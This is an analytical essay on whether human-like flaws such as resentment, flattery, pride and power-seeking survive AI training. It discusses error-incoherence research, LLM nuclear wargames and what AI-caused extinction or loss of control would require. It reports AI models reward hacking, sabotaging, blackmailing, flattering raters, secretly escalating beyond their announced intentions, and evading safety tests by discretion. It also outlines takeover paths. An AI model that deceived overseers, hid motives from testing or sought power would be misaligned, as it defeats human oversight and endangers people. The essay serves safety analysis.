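The selection argument is that greater ability should remove the flaws that hurt performance and leave many of those that don't. For example, training will weaken a model's habit of letting irrelevant numbers distort its calculations, because the habit produces wrong answers. But a model that resents its users and gives the same answers as a contented one will get the same score, so nothing in the scoring weakens the resentment.

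A common kind of reward training also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. If every answer that shows a trait gets one score and every other answer gets another, the ideal result of such training is:

odds of the trait after training = odds before × e^(k × (score with the trait − score without it))

Here k is larger when the training lets the model move further. The table uses invented scores and a k of 10.

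| Trait | Effect on the score | How often it appears before | How often it appears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction by irrelevant numbers | −0.3 | 10% | 0.55% |
| Resentment that never affects the work | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Flattery that raters enjoy | +0.2 | 10% | 45% |

### Which flaws would survive

Errors of judgment should fade fastest where someone can check the answer. That may be why every model in the study of 16 human biases bet on the more likely colour each time, while most people didn't. Moral advice can't be checked this way, and Huang found that neither newer nor larger models were reliably less biased when giving it. Flattery is an important exception to this pattern, because raters may reward it even when the facts are clear.

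The decision whether to trust a rival in a nuclear crisis also has no answer key. A model could become excellent at physics and programming and still make that decision poorly.

The argument also applies more to some motives than to others. Panic often makes work worse, so training for results should reduce it. A patient desire for power need not harm the work and might even improve it, as it does in an employee who wants a promotion. Training could therefore reduce panic but leave the desire for power in place.

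A motive can change during training even if it doesn't directly affect the score, because training one trait can change others. Training that rewarded cheating on programming tests also led to sabotage, and training on thoughtful ethical advice reduced blackmail. The selection argument also applies to virtues, which training may leave alone or weaken, and the argument doesn't show that a model had a dangerous motive to begin with.

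Group failings can survive because developers often score one agent on one task. If each agent does its own part well, none loses points for a fault in the whole. Greater ability did not reliably remove this failing in the experiments on sepsis and news. Developers could instead score the team's finished product, so that agents would lose points for leaving it unchecked.

### Consistent errors and random ones

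Able systems might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or by doing different wrong things at different times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens by giving models the same question many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here means how far the average answer is from the right one, which is broader than what psychologists mean by the word. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence".

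Suppose an archer's two arrows land 4 cm and 2 cm to the right of the target. The average miss is 3 cm to the right, so bias² is 9, the variance is 1, and the total error is 10. The incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, which is 10%. If another archer's arrows land 4 cm to the right and 2 cm to the left, the total error is still 10, but bias² is 1 and the variance is 9, so the incoherence is 90%. Adjusting the sights would help the first archer much more than the second.

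Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, though not every model on every task. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But even among answers to the same question, the random share of errors was larger in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

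The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, they got better at identifying the lowest point faster than they got better at reaching it reliably.

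Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their results are good evidence against assuming that a more intelligent system must be more single-minded, but weaker evidence that capable systems will be erratic. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the model has become much steadier. The results therefore don't contradict Amodei's remark that models are becoming more coherent over long tasks.

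The tests also used tasks whose scoring the researchers considered sound. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer other mistakes. Flattery and reward hacking are examples. A very capable model that had learned to flatter would consistently tell people what they want to hear.

### What an erratic system could do

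To carry out a long plot, an AI system has to stick with it. Suppose a plan to seize power takes 200 steps, and at each step the system has a 2% chance of dropping the plan for good. The system will finish about 1.8% of the time. If the chance at each step is 0.1%, it will finish about 82% of the time.

A single bad action can cause an accident. An agent that manages a hospital's records could delete them and then go back to doing its job perfectly. An inherited vice that appeared in only a few runs could also hurt someone, even though it would involve no lasting plan.

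Incoherence may not protect people for long, because customers want systems that finish long tasks, which gives developers a strong reason to make them reliable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so an average of 16 had about a sixteenth of the variance of one. They point out that a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. But it could compare many drafts of a plan before acting.

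### A thousand advisers with one flaw

Averaging the answers did not reduce o4-mini's bias. Asking many copies of a model for advice has the same problem, because their random errors tend to cancel out but their shared errors remain.

The difference is much greater with many more advisers than the three in the radar example. If 1,000 advisers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in 10^700. If the advisers are identical copies with the same flaw, the chance of a wrong majority stays at 1%.

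Using several different models would help a great deal if their errors were independent. With 100 copies each of ten such models, a wrong majority requires at least six models to fail at once, which happens about twice in 10 billion questions. But if all ten models share a blind spot that misleads them on 0.1% of questions, the majority is wrong at least that often, or about five million times as often as with independent errors. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so models from different companies may offer less protection than the same number of independent models would.

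Copies that share a flaw don't always fail together. If the 1,000 copies work on unrelated questions, about ten of them will be wrong at any time, and the damage will be scattered. The danger is greatest when many copies respond to the same event, such as a false report of an attack, or when one copy checks another's work.

Real copies also disagree more than the example assumes. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models each question about nuclear policy five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model's five answers all matched only 43% of the time. A government would often see that disagreement, but only if it asked the same question several times.

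### Nuclear crises played by machines

Nobody can test an AI system in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

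At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
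| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons only 17% of the time and lost to both other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time.

Some of the models' reasoning resembled human pride. A Claude model playing a declining superpower wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak". GPT-5.2 often overestimated its opponents' restraint. Historians find similar wishful thinking in leaders before the First World War.

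But the game's rules explain part of the result. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, so a model that conceded while its rival escalated would lose ground. A large enough lead won the game outright. The game also included random accidents that could only make an action more extreme, a flaw that *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises. Two of the three all-out wars happened because accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices to the maximum, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

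A small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) also suggests that a game's rules may cause escalation. The AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear powers and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also invent their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

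Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions instead of having them play whole games, and named real countries. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers about escalation chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, mostly threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Even that rate could add up over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, and a 1.9% chance at each one would lead to nuclear use in about 45% of games if the decisions were independent. That is still less than half the rate Payne found.

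### Were the models more aggressive than people?

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't settle this question. In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues tested five models. All five escalated in some form, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) directly compared human experts with language models in a wargame. 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts in the same game, which offered 21 possible actions but no nuclear weapons.

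GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more likely than people to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. After starting cautiously, teams of people turned aggressive in the second half 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. The margins of error were wide, especially for the human teams.

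The models were poor at imitating human variety. Their simulated experts rarely disagreed, and a team of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer game about the Arctic. The AI adversary put real pressure on the human players, but it tended to behave too rationally and could miss the effects of a leader's psychology. Both findings count against the idea that models simply act like hot-headed people.

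In this comparison, then, models were more escalatory than people in some respects and less so in others. The comparison used models from 2023 and 2024, and it is little evidence of how experts would have played Payne's nuclear game. League and Dawson note that people also tend to act more readily in games than in reality, so even if we knew how often experts used nuclear weapons in the game, that would be a doubtful guide to what real leaders would do.

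### Inherited aggression or missing fear

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think models escalate because of what people have written about nuclear strategy. Classic books focus on threats and resolve. Threats only deter enemies who believe them, so governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

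If so, the models have learned behavior from human writing that is worse than how people actually act. A model that learned about nuclear strategy from public threats might be more aggressive than any of the officials who made them. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Associations with Hiroshima and Nagasaki could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the languages.

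Another possibility Payne suggests is that the models lacked fear, a human weakness that protects people. Intense fear influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. A model can write about the horror of nuclear war without having anything that works as fear does in people. Payne also warns that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because few crises have been severe enough to test it.

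These games are useful mainly as evidence that a model's restraint depends on details such as a deadline, an instruction or the wording of a question. They can't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in reality, because a model can play them without treating the deaths as real.

AI is also more likely to advise on a nuclear launch than to order one. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of launch decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could help people start one by amplifying their blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Human control gives little protection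 if a frightened president has ten minutes to decide and every adviser relies on the same mistaken model.

### What extinction would take

Even a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes his team's search for ways AI could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that no such scenario would hold up, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

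The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that exploding them all would probably leave survivors, since there are too few to irradiate all farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The team also thought a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

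According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. He says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though somebody might unintentionally build an AI with all four.

A human-like flaw would supply very little of what human extinction requires. An error of judgment might lead a system to start a war, but not to hunt down the survivors. Hatred of humanity might give it that objective, but it would still need factories and power stations. The system would also need great ability, wide access and persistence, and the people and other AI systems defending against it would have to fail.

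Vermeer's standard is deliberately strict, because his team counted only the death of everyone. A war that left a million people alive would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if civilisation never recovered. An irreversible loss of control also requires less than extinction does:

| Requirement | To kill everyone | To take control permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction, according to Vermeer | Any aim that human control would obstruct |
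| Physical systems | Enough to reach even isolated survivors | Enough to defeat or starve any resistance |
| Secrecy and human help | Until too few people remain to recover | Until people can no longer take control back |
| Independence from people | Needed before the work is finished | Not needed while people can be forced or paid to work |

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. The difficulty of reaching every remote island matters less if nobody can stop the AI from trying again.

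This reply is convincing about what could happen after control is lost, but it doesn't make losing control more likely. The AI would still have to get past governments, security teams and rival systems, and stay in power afterwards. Gradual disempowerment could happen without that conflict, because institutions would hand over control themselves, but it doesn't require an AI with a human-like flaw.

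### Clumsy villains

Human failings can also ruin plots, because vain people boast, angry people act too soon, and frightened people confess. Claude wasted its leverage for blackmail when researchers strongly increased its "angry" pattern. A calm system with an alien goal might wait until it could do more damage, but a system with human weaknesses might give itself away while it could still do only limited damage, and developers could learn from the failure.

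Clumsiness does not always prevent a catastrophe. Mao's pride contributed to the famine in China because the people who saw the mistake couldn't correct it. An AI system that already had access to weapons or power grids could also do great harm before anyone reacted.

Catching the clumsy systems also changes which ones remain. Suppose 100 versions of a model have a dangerous motive, and 90 are clumsy and 10 are discreet. Tests catch 95% of the clumsy versions but only 20% of the discreet ones, so on average 4.5 clumsy versions and 8 discreet ones get through. Testing has removed almost nine-tenths of the dangerous versions, but the discreet share has risen from 10% to 64%. Developers who then see no more obvious misbehaviour should feel safer, but not as safe as its absence suggests.

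Payne's games show why a model's good record can mislead. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Among its more extreme actions, 60% to 70% went further than it had announced. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited that restraint as a reason not to expect such an attack.
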